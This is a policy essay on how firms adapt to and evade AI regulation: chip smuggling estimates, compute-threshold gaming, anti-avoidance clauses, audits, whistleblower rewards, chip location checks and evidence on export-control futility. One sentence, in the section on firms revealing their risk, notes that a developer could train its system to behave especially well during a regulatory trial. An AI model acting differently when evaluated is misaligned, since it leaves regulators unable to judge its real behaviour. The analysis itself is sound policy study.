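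CNAS expected smugglers to move only hundreds of chips in 2023, because Chinese buyers could still legally get the A800 and H800. It gave three reasons to expect larger operations later: AI would become a higher priority for China, the gap between legal and restricted chips would widen, and there would be more restricted chips to divert.

### How the 2023 forecasts turned out

The prediction that smuggling would grow was right, but the central forecast was far too low. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 chips in 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 110,000 to 751,000. That estimate is about 50 times the central forecast and above the top of the forecast's 95 percent interval. Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval is 20 times the central forecast.

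Epoch AI's figure is an estimate, and part of its method comes from a later CNAS model that Grunewald co-wrote. But evidence that doesn't depend on a guess about undetected smuggling supports the same conclusion. The *Financial Times* traced $1 billion of chips to about three months of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 24,000 chips. That is nearly the 25,000 that the forecast gave a 20 percent chance of reaching in the whole year.

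The cloud-front route closely resembles the Supermicro case, the largest alleged scheme. Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in that case over 2024 and 2025. Grunewald and Aird had expected fronts to keep their orders small enough to avoid press attention. If each of their two fronts had bought 40,000 chips a year instead of 8,000, their formula would give about 63,000, still well below Epoch AI's lower bound. Larger orders therefore explain only part of the gap between the two estimates, and much of the rest is smuggling that Epoch AI infers but nobody has documented.

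The model may also have omitted the effect of profit on the number of smugglers. Grunewald and Aird calculated that cloud fronts could break even by charging about 3 percent above the normal price, and warned that actual prices could be much higher. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Profits that large should attract new smugglers, but the model fixed the likely number of fronts in advance.

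The conditions make the forecast harder to judge. Entrepreneurs seem to have done much of the known smuggling, and there is no clear evidence that the state backed them. If it didn't, the first condition failed and the forecast formally doesn't apply, although it would be odd for smugglers to move more chips without the state's help than Grunewald and Aird expected with it. The second condition probably failed too, because Washington extended its licence requirement to more countries two weeks after their report. That extension should have reduced smuggling, so it can't explain why the forecast was too low, but the same rules also banned the A800 and H800, which gave buyers a new reason to smuggle.

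### Scoring predicted responses

Grunewald and Aird's forecast was wrong but still useful, because they published numbers that others could check. Anyone who tests a rule with an exercise or simulation could also publish checkable numbers before the rule takes effect. *Thumb on the scale* follows this practice for its experiment, with predictions written before the first results and each one scored afterwards.

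A prediction that "some firms will try to get around the rule" is too vague to score. A better one for the November 2026 rule on remote access would be: "By 31 December 2027, a court filing or official notice will describe a Chinese company using more than 12 million TPP across several unlinked data centres." It names an actor, a response, a date and the evidence that would settle it. (If the evidence has to be public, the probability should allow for the chance that nobody finds out.)

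Each prediction needs a probability with the rule and another without it, since firms might do the same thing anyway. Grunewald and Aird similarly put the chance of more than 25,000 smuggled chips at about one in five without new measures, and at one in twenty or less if the government adopted all six of their recommendations. Testers can directly check only the prediction for the option the government chooses. If officials change the draft because of a prediction, the testers should record new predictions for the revised text. They can also leave sensitive predictions with an outside auditor until publishing them no longer helps people evade the rule.

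A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if the response happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always predicts 50 percent scores 0.25. On the question of whether smugglers would move more than 25,000 chips, the 2023 forecast of 20 percent scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, assuming they did.

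One bad miss like this can decide which method looks better. Here are two sets of invented predictions for the same rule:

| Response within a year | Role-play | Simulation | Happened? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A seller offers a redesigned chip just under the limit | 80% | 60% | Yes |
| Smugglers move more than 25,000 chips | 20% | 50% | Yes |
| A large buyer moves its headquarters | 30% | 40% | No |
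| The main seller leaves the market | 10% | 20% | No |
| **Brier score** | **0.20** | **0.15** | |

The simulation has the better score, but only because of the smuggling question. Without that question, role-play would score better by 0.05 to 0.12. A fair comparison would need dozens of predictions about many different rules. Responses to the same rule provide less evidence because they often share a cause, such as a sudden rise in demand for chips.

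## How can a rule be changed so that adaptation does less damage?

The right change to a rule depends on how firms are getting around it. Putting a tracker on every chip does nothing about a model that is slightly too small to regulate, and smuggling would continue under a better compute threshold. Every change also adds a burden, much of which falls on firms that were already complying.

### Thresholds that are harder to game

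A developer has a reason to keep a model just below a threshold if doing so reliably exempts it from duties. The EU AI Act makes this less reliable by letting the European Commission designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. *Article 52* allows the Commission to do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation if it has new reasons.

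Annex XIII of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires the Commission to consider several criteria besides computation, including a model's benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. A model is presumed to have a large reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

Let D be what a developer saves by avoiding the duties, L what it loses by selling a weaker model, and *d* the probability that the Commission designates the model anyway. Staying below the threshold pays if

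(1 − *d*) × D > L.

With invented figures of €5 million for D and €3 million for L, the developer stays below the threshold only if *d* is under 40 percent. If distillation makes L close to zero, the developer will stay below even when *d* is high, but designation would still impose the duties.

This power takes effort to use because the Commission has to find the models itself. It also makes developers well below the threshold less certain whether they will be regulated. The Commission doesn't seem to have publicly designated any model yet, and if it never does, developers will reasonably treat *d* as zero.

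Changing how a law combines its criteria can also make it harder to avoid. A company can escape California's heaviest duties by falling short on either computation or revenue. If meeting one criterion were enough to trigger those duties, a company would have to fall short on both to escape them, but the duties would also apply to companies with large revenues and small models.

Regulators can also add up separate training runs. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and combines them into one. The total is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component, because the combined model mostly uses capabilities its components already have. They acknowledge that developers could hide computation this way, and suggest counting the sum if there is evidence of developers doing so. Counting the sum from the start would burden developers who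 gain little from combining old models.

The Commission can also change the threshold itself. Erben and colleagues describe three ways to decide when, and how developers could exploit each:

- *Tie it to the largest known training run,* for example at a tenth of that run's computation. A leading developer could hide a large run to keep the threshold low for its rivals, or announce one to raise the threshold above its own mid-sized models.
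- *Review it on fixed dates.* Developers could time their projects around the reviews.
- *Let an expert body assess it continuously.* This needs permanent staff and gives developers less certainty, and developers could still choose what to disclose and when. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer this option.

They also recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the most advanced models. That would save regulators work, but it would give a different group of developers a reason to stay just below the new threshold.

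### Anti-avoidance clauses

Tax authorities have long dealt with arrangements that satisfy the wording of a law but defeat its purpose. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities ignore such an arrangement and tax people as if they had not made it. American courts reached a similar result without one. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court rejected a "reorganisation" in which a woman created a company, used it to pass shares to herself at a lower tax rate, and dissolved it within days.

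Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule since 1988. Courts ask whether an arrangement produced a tax benefit, whether the taxpayer made it mainly for that benefit, and whether it abused the purpose of the law. In two cases under the rule, decided on the same day in 2005, the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a lender's deductions on trailers it had bought and leased back to the seller, but disallowed losses that investors had acquired from an insolvent lender.

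A later case, *Deans Knight* (2023), resembles a problem in the November 2026 chip rule. Canadian law restricts a company's use of old tax losses once somebody else acquires control of it. An investor used a contract to gain much of the practical effect of control over Deans Knight without acquiring legal control. The Supreme Court ruled seven to one against the company. A similar anti-avoidance clause in the chip rule could let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treat a start-up as Chinese if it moved its headquarters to Singapore to escape the rule while its controlling founders stayed in Beijing.

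*Deans Knight* also shows that such a clause can leave companies uncertain for years. The company won at trial and lost on appeal, and the final ruling came about 15 years after the deal. A data-centre operator can't wait that long to learn whether it may serve a customer. Britain limits the uncertainty by applying its 2013 rule only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as reasonable, and by making tax officials consult an independent panel before they use it. This protects ordinary tax planning but lets more borderline arrangements through.

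Anti-avoidance clauses work best when an arrangement has little purpose other than avoiding the law, such as paying an employee abroad to read out an AI system's decisions. They are much weaker against a small model distilled from a large one, because developers also have a business reason to make small models, which are cheaper to run. In 2024 Canada lowered its test from the *main* purpose of an arrangement to *one of* its main purposes. A regulator using a similar test could reach more distilled models, but could also catch developers who made an ordinary business decision with the threshold in mind.

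A court or regulator can also interpret an existing duty according to its purpose. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues for this approach to the duty to report serious incidents, which depends on a single definition. It notes that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason.

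### Random audits and rewards for informers

Evasion becomes less attractive when firms can't predict who will be inspected or when. In the simulated markets described earlier, random audits did little by themselves, but real audits have had larger effects. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) describes a randomised experiment on road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Raising the probability of a government audit from 4 percent to 100 percent reduced missing spending by 8 percentage points, but officials adapted by giving more project jobs to their relatives.

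Whistleblower rewards make detection more likely by giving insiders a reason to report violations. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected to people who report illegal chip exports. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill still needed House approval.

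In the earlier invented example, a reseller gains $20 million by smuggling, spends $3 million on hiding it and risks a $60 million fine. An employee who reported the scheme could receive $6–18 million. If three employees know about it and each wants $6 million to keep quiet, the reseller would have to pay them $18 million, which is more than the $17 million it has left after paying to hide the smuggling.

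The reward gives people much less reason to report a smuggler that is a shell company with no money to pay a fine. Still, American fraud cases suggest that rewards can work. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in health care, where rewards are often available, and 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Rewards would also bring BIS weak or malicious reports to sort through.

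### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips are where they should be. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker who had to consent agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). The act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

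The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and lets it choose among methods such as on-site inspections and electronic location checks. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, because an operator that knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive. The Commerce Department could probably fix this by making the dates unpredictable.

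Electronic checks can use the time a chip takes to answer a signal. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than

200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km

from the server that sent the signal. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Johor, so a chip there could not answer a server in Johor in less than 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay an answer but can't make it arrive sooner. The check also needs a secure way to identify the chip, or else a different chip in Johor could answer for it.

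The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other companies, called such chip tracking "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

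Nvidia already has a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program on their servers that sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. The tool can also prove cryptographically that Blackwell and later chips are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It cannot do this for the older H100 and H200.

In early November 2026 the tool was still voluntary for most customers, and Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from all of them (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties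 for refusing the tool, which covers more than 100,000 chips. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported at least 136,000.

Nvidia's monitoring software can't switch chips off, and Nvidia has argued that a "kill switch" would give hackers a way in (Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*; Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025)). A smuggler can therefore remove the software and keep using the chips. But if operators have to run the software, inspectors have a reason to visit when a chip stops reporting.

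Location checks can't show who is using a chip. If they make smuggling harder, more Chinese companies may rent chips abroad, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) already calls a path of least resistance. Closing that route requires data centres to check their customers, which costs money and may lose them business.

### Getting firms to reveal more than the minimum

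A regulator can respond to minimal compliance by checking what firms report. Erben and colleagues recommend two separate estimates of training computation, one from the size of the model and its training data and the other from the hardware.

Suppose a developer reports training 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its records show 8,000 H100s running for 60 days at 40 percent of their capacity:

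8,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (5.2 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The two estimates normally agree within a factor of 2, so a 2.6-fold gap needs an explanation. The explanation may be innocent, such as other work on the same chips. But the developer has to give the regulator information that competitors would like to have.

In *The Economics of Regulating AI* (2026), the economist Roland Fryer argues that a regulator can't see how risky a firm is, so it should offer a menu of duties designed so that each firm's choice reveals its risk. *WSJ Opinion*, a summary of his article, describes two tracks. On track A, a firm opens itself fully to a certified auditor and gets lighter duties. On track B, it discloses nothing but is strictly liable, meaning that it pays for any harm it causes even if it was careful.

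The menu works if each kind of firm finds its intended track cheaper:

cost of A < cost of B, for a safe firm

cost of B < cost of A, for a risky firm.

In an invented example, a safe firm has a 0.3 percent chance each year of causing €1 billion of harm, and a risky firm has a 2 percent chance. On track B, the expected cost is €3 million for the safe firm and €20 million for the risky one. On track A, a firm pays €1 million for the audit, plus €40 million if the auditor finds a serious danger. The auditor finds one in 90 percent of risky firms and never wrongly accuses a safe firm.

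| Firm | Track A | Track B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | €1 million | €3 million | A |
| Risky | 1 + 0.9 × 40 = €37 million | €20 million | B |

Both conditions hold, but only because the auditor is accurate. If the auditor found fewer than 47.5 percent of the dangers, the risky firm would choose track A and get the lighter duties. If the auditor wrongly accused more than 5 percent of safe firms, the safe firm would choose track B. A firm that selects its own auditor, as employers in New York City do, may well choose an inaccurate one.

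The menu also fails if firms can't pay for the harm they cause. If each firm has only €50 million, track B costs the risky one 2 percent of €50 million, or €1 million, and the safe one €150,000. Both choose track B, so the regulator can't tell from their choices which firm is risky. Compulsory insurance could fix this if insurers were willing to cover such large losses.

Some firms don't know how risky they are. For such cases, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator either allow immediate release or require a limited trial and use the results to decide whether to allow release. This policy achieves the best outcome in the paper's theoretical model. In practice, however, a developer could train its system to behave especially well during the trial.

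### Deciding on changes in advance

One way to avoid delays like the 37 months BIS took over chips rented abroad is to decide in advance what evidence will lead to a change. In *Adaptive policies, policy analysis, and policy-making* (2001), Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave call the facts to be monitored "signposts" and the values that set off a response "triggers". An AI regulator's list might look like this, with invented triggers:

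| Signpost | Trigger | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unusually capable models just below 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 in a year | Request records and test the models |
| Chips that stop answering location checks | 5% of an operator's chips | Unannounced inspection |
| A restricted company's rented capacity at unlinked sites | 12 million TPP in total | Count its sites together |

A trigger based on the number of models just below a compute threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose 4 models a year normally fall between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and 4 more would join them if every developer that could easily shrink its training run to stay below the threshold did so. If the counts vary randomly around these averages (a Poisson distribution), a trigger set at 9 or more models gives a false alarm in 2 percent of years but detects the avoidance in only 41 percent. Setting it at 7 or more raises detection to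 69 percent and false alarms to 11 percent.

Counting only models that perform unusually well for their reported computation would help. If 1 of the 4 ordinary models and all 4 of the models that developers shrank fit this description, avoidance would raise the average from 1 to 5.

| Trigger | False alarm in a year | Chance of detecting avoidance in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 models of any kind | 11% | 69% |
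| 9 models of any kind | 2% | 41% |
| 4 unusually capable models | 2% | 73% |

This trigger misses developers who simply accept a weaker model, but those models are also less of a concern.

The first response should impose little burden, because even a good trigger is sometimes wrong. When four such models appear, the AI Office could ask their developers for training records and planning documents and test the models itself. It could then recommend designation for those that seem dangerous. It would propose a lower threshold only if the trigger were reached two years in a row. Chance alone would cause that in about one of every 2,800 pairs of years.

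Developers could adapt to the trigger too, by aiming for 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The AI Office could announce that it watches for clusters below the threshold without publishing the exact range, but this would make the Office's actions harder for developers to predict.

Timing a threshold change is also difficult. Training runs take about two to six months, and Erben and colleagues want regulators to avoid changing the threshold during one. But if a change covers only runs that start after a certain date, developers have a reason to start early. Applying it to models released more than six months after the announcement would protect most runs already under way and give developers less to gain from rushing.

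### Clear rules and broad standards

Under a clear rule, such as a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer knows whether it is covered, but also how to stay just below the line. A broad standard, such as "high-impact capabilities", is harder to avoid because changing one number isn't enough, but two regulators may apply it differently to the same model.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, because someone has to work out what a standard means in each case. Rules therefore make more sense for situations that come up often. By this reasoning, a standard suits the few developers of the most advanced models better than it suits the thousands of employers that use hiring software.

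A standard is only harder to skirt if somebody other than the firm applies it, which rarely happens under New York City's hiring law.

Vagueness can also make firms overcautious. Fryer says that companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that outperformed human judgement on merit, because the legal risk was too great. He blames broad laws such as Illinois's, and concludes that such laws increase discrimination in practice. He may be right, but he doesn't name the companies or give data, so his account is weak evidence for such a general claim.

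The EU AI Act combines the two approaches. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the standard is "high-impact capabilities", and a model is presumed to meet it if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Most developers can rely on the number, and the Commission can use its judgement near the threshold. The basic definition of a general-purpose model is vaguer. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the vagueness as probably deliberate, to allow for new technology, but notes that companies still have to assess their models closely to learn whether the Act applies.

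### The cost of frequent changes

Many firms may have to pay for a rule change aimed at a few. Firms that comply have to read every new version, retrain staff and sometimes redo finished work. In a hypothetical example, a revision costs 200 compliant firms €50,000 each, or €10 million in total, and closes a gap that 4 developers use. The revision is worth making only if it prevents more than €10 million of harm, an average of €2.5 million per developer.

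Even a change that helps firms can be expensive if it comes late. In early 2026, companies with high-risk AI systems didn't know whether their duties would begin that August or in December 2027, according to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*. The EU later postponed the duties, so companies that had prepared on time had spent money early, while those that had waited had saved it. Both groups now have a reason to wait next time.

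The International Center for Law & Economics recommends periodic reviews and sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Planned reviews let firms prepare for several changes at once. A sunset clause is riskier because a firm that expects a rule to lapse in two years may put off buying a safety system that would take five years to pay for itself.

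## How strong is the evidence that AI rules will simply be evaded?

People who say that AI rules will simply be evaded can mean that some people will break the rules, that evasion will cancel the rules' effect, or that the rules will make the original problem worse. Nearly all the evidence comes from US export controls on AI chips. It firmly supports the first claim, but that is the weakest of the three objections to the policy.

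### Who makes each claim

American officials openly acknowledge chip smuggling. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in early 2026, "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on" (*US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang denied this for years but now says that chips get to China "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026).

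People can accept this and still want stricter controls. Peters agreed that higher penalties were "really key" and said that more money would pay for more agents. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, lists smuggling, intermediaries and remote access as ways around the controls, and then demands that the government close them.

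The explicit claim that evasion cancels the effect is less common. In July 2025, the business site Quartz wrote that a thriving black market "has made the policy discussion largely academic". Gina Raimondo, whose Commerce Department introduced the 2022 controls, told the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand", but she wasn't talking mainly about smuggling. She also compared the controls to speed bumps, which suggests she thought they slowed China down.

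Daniel Castro makes the strongest claim in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026). He argues that the controls pushed Chinese companies to build their own technology, and that the likely result is "a stronger competitor, not a weaker one". Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations.

The economist Albert Hirschman studied two centuries of such arguments in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). His "futility thesis" holds that a reform will leave things much as they were. Alexis de Tocqueville argued in this way that the French Revolution had changed less than people thought, because the monarchy had already centralised France. The "perversity thesis" holds that a reform will produce the opposite of what it intends, as critics of the English Poor Laws did when they said that relief for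 the poor created more poverty. (Hirschman's third thesis, "jeopardy", is that a reform endangers something valuable that already exists. Castro makes this argument too, when he warns that American companies are losing revenue and influence.)

Hirschman noticed that futility and perversity arguments fit together badly, because futility assumes a world that barely responds to policy and perversity assumes one that responds strongly. The same tension appears in the chip debate. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* says the best argument against stricter controls is that they give Huawei a protected home market. But if smugglers had supplied all the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies wanted, Huawei would have had little protection. A critic can consistently argue that the controls hurt China now but will help it later. This is close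 to the view of Castro, who concedes that the controls caused delays and forced companies to accept weaker technology. But it is inconsistent with the claim that evasion has already cancelled the controls' effect.

Hirschman's account is a reason to ask for separate evidence for each claim. It doesn't refute the claims, because some reforms are futile or perverse.

### A third of China's computing capacity

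The most striking figure in favour of futility comes from Epoch AI. It puts the publicly alleged cases of smuggling at almost 300,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), about a quarter of the capacity that China had bought legally or made at home by the end of 2025. That implies about 1.2 million H100e from legal and domestic sources. With Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled, the smuggled share of the total was

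660,000 / (660,000 + 1,200,000) ≈ 35 percent.

The 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e gives a share between 19 and 57 percent, if we treat the 1.2 million as exact.

This is a lot of smuggling, but we can't tell from it how much of the policy's effect was cancelled. A high share of smuggled chips can even be a sign that a rule works. Suppose a country smuggles in 600,000 H100e and gets 1.2 million legally, so a third of its capacity is smuggled. If a rule then cuts its legal supply to 300,000 and smuggling stays the same, the smuggled share doubles to two-thirds while the country's total capacity halves.

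To measure leakage, we need to know what China would have bought freely. Let N be the capacity China would have had without the controls, L what it got from legal and domestic sources, and S what it smuggled. The share of the shortfall that smuggling filled is

S / (N − L).

The futility claim needs this share to be close to 100 percent.

Nobody knows N, but Epoch AI also says that 660,000 H100e was about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, which puts the world total at about 22 million H100e. The next table shows the result for different assumptions about how much of that total China would have had.

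| China's share of world capacity without controls (assumed) | Shortfall before smuggling (H100e) | Share of it that smuggling filled | Capacity China still lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.0 million | 66% (29–160%) | 15% |
| 15% | 2.1 million | 31% (14–76%) | 44% |
| 20% | 3.2 million | 21% (9–50%) | 58% |
| 25% | 4.3 million | 15% (7–37%) | 66% |

The ranges in brackets use the ends of Epoch AI's interval, and the last column uses its median. At the median, smuggling would have cancelled the whole effect only if China would otherwise have had about 8.5 percent of the world's capacity.

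Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls, which supports the lower rows. But that revenue included products other than AI chips, and American technology companies have since greatly increased their spending on data centres. Chinese companies might not have matched that growth even with unrestricted access to chips, so 10 or 15 percent isn't absurd. The table also holds China's domestic production fixed, although the controls probably raised it.

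### Rented chips change the answer

Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk roughly estimates at 1.03 million H100 equivalents. Adding them brings the capacity available to Chinese companies to about 2.9 million, or 13 percent of the world total. Whether the controls reduced that capacity depends on what share Chinese companies would have had without them: if 20 percent, they lost about a third of their capacity, and if 10 percent, they lost none.

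This is the strongest case for futility, but it depends on a low guess for the counterfactual and a very uncertain estimate of renting. It also depends mostly on avoidance, since companies treated renting as lawful until November 2026. The case therefore shows that the rule had a large gap, not that people will break any rule the government writes.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a lower figure for renting. It estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If so, smuggled chips make up a little over a quarter of the capacity inside China, well within the range from Epoch AI's figures. This agreement adds only a little confidence, because smuggling estimates tend to rely on the same few investigations. For example,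 Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) links the institute's assumption for 2026 to an earlier CNAS estimate.

### What the price of smuggled chips shows

Restricted chips sell in China for more than the world price. If smuggling were easy and unlimited, competition between smugglers would push the price down to roughly the world level. In one of Epoch AI's cases, a reseller charged $103 million for servers that cost about $50 million from the manufacturer, and in another the figures were $230 million and $180 million. Expansión, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in July 2026 that black-market prices had doubled in recent months.

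A premium shows that the controls make chips more expensive, but the effect on quantity depends on how sensitive buyers are to price. In a standard model of demand, a buyer who has to pay P times the ordinary price buys

P^(−ε)

times as many chips, where ε is the price elasticity. If the price doubles and ε is 1, the buyer gets half as many. If ε is 0.3, because the buyer is rich and desperate, it still gets 81 percent. The premium alone therefore can't distinguish a large loss of computing capacity from a mere transfer of money to smugglers.

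High grey-market prices in China could also have other causes. A worldwide shortage raises grey-market prices everywhere, so a researcher would have to compare Chinese prices with resale prices in countries without restrictions. Beijing's own limits on imports also make legal alternatives scarcer, which lets smugglers charge more.

### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Chinese companies have often said they lack chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. After the remote-access rule of November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow, according to Hindustan Times. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years.

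Such statements are some evidence, because a listed company gains little by telling investors that its products will be late. But a company may blame Washington for a delay that has other causes, and American developers, who face no export controls, also complain of shortages.

Castro, by contrast, writes that China has an enormous amount of computing power, much of it unused. Both could be true, because data centres with the wrong chips can stand idle while developers wait for better ones.

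The most specific accounts come from anonymous sources. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot rents most of its training capacity abroad. If it lost that access entirely, it expects the gap between its major models to grow from the usual six months to a year or more. A source said capacity inside China couldn't make up the difference. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for chips in an Indonesian data centre.

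Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. The new rule can't explain much of that delay, because it took effect only on 19 November. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against competitors who distil their models, and thought the rule could delay GLM-5.5 further, into 2027.

Early evidence from data centres also suggests that Chinese customers did not simply ignore the rule. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. But existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), so some customers may have paused rather than left.

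Companies are already adapting to the rule. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told Hindustan Times that middlemen might be able to lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The rule's effect may therefore be largest in its first months.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

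The controls are meant to limit what China can do with AI, not to make chips expensive. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Other measures give very different results. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent in April 2026. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported scores on another index of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 28 percent. These figures don't show that the gap grew tenfold in seven months, because the indexes use different tests and the second had recently changed its method in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models.

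A seven-month gap doesn't show that the controls worked. The series begins after the first controls, so it has no earlier period for comparison. American companies also have more money, which could give them a lead even without chip restrictions. Caixin Global puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion.

Nor does the small size of the gap show that they failed. James Sanders of CNAS explains in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* that the most advanced models need ever more computing power, while any *given* level of capability needs less each year. A developer with fewer chips can therefore keep following at a distance. CSIS cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result threefold each year. If that were the only way to catch up, a developer with 1/k of its rival's computation would trail by

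log(k) / log(3) years.

A tenfold disadvantage would mean a delay of about 25 months. A delay of seven months corresponds to only a 1.9-fold disadvantage.

The actual gap is thus smaller than one would expect from a large chip shortage. Chinese developers may have more computation for their best models than the shortage suggests, because they could be smuggling chips, renting computing power or concentrating it on a few projects. They may also have better algorithms, or learn from American models through distillation. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (Reuters, 2026) says that distillation could undercut the chip controls. Distillation doesn't require smuggled chips, so a policy that stopped all smuggling could still have only a modest effect on models.

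The controls have probably cost Chinese developers money and left them with less computing capacity, but their effect on Chinese models is much less certain. Even *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an industry expert who says the gap in models could last "for quite some time". He attributes the gap to the cost of large training clusters, which was already high before American restrictions raised it.

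### Why evasion is easier to see than compliance

Reports of evasion are a poor guide to how common it is. Suppose 1,000 companies trade in controlled chips and 50 of them smuggle. Investigators catch 12, and each case makes the news. A reader may overestimate evasion because she sees no stories about the 950 companies that obeyed the law, or underestimate it because she sees none about the 38 smugglers who got away. The news would be the same if 500 companies smuggled and investigators still caught 12.

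Investigators' findings also depend on which records they can search. The American nonprofit C4ADS traced only 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, in about half a year of purchases by Chinese universities and other institutions. In trade data from 2022 to 2025, it found $13.4 million of chips that passed through countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the largest route in the C4ADS report is shell companies, which exist to hide who the buyer is.

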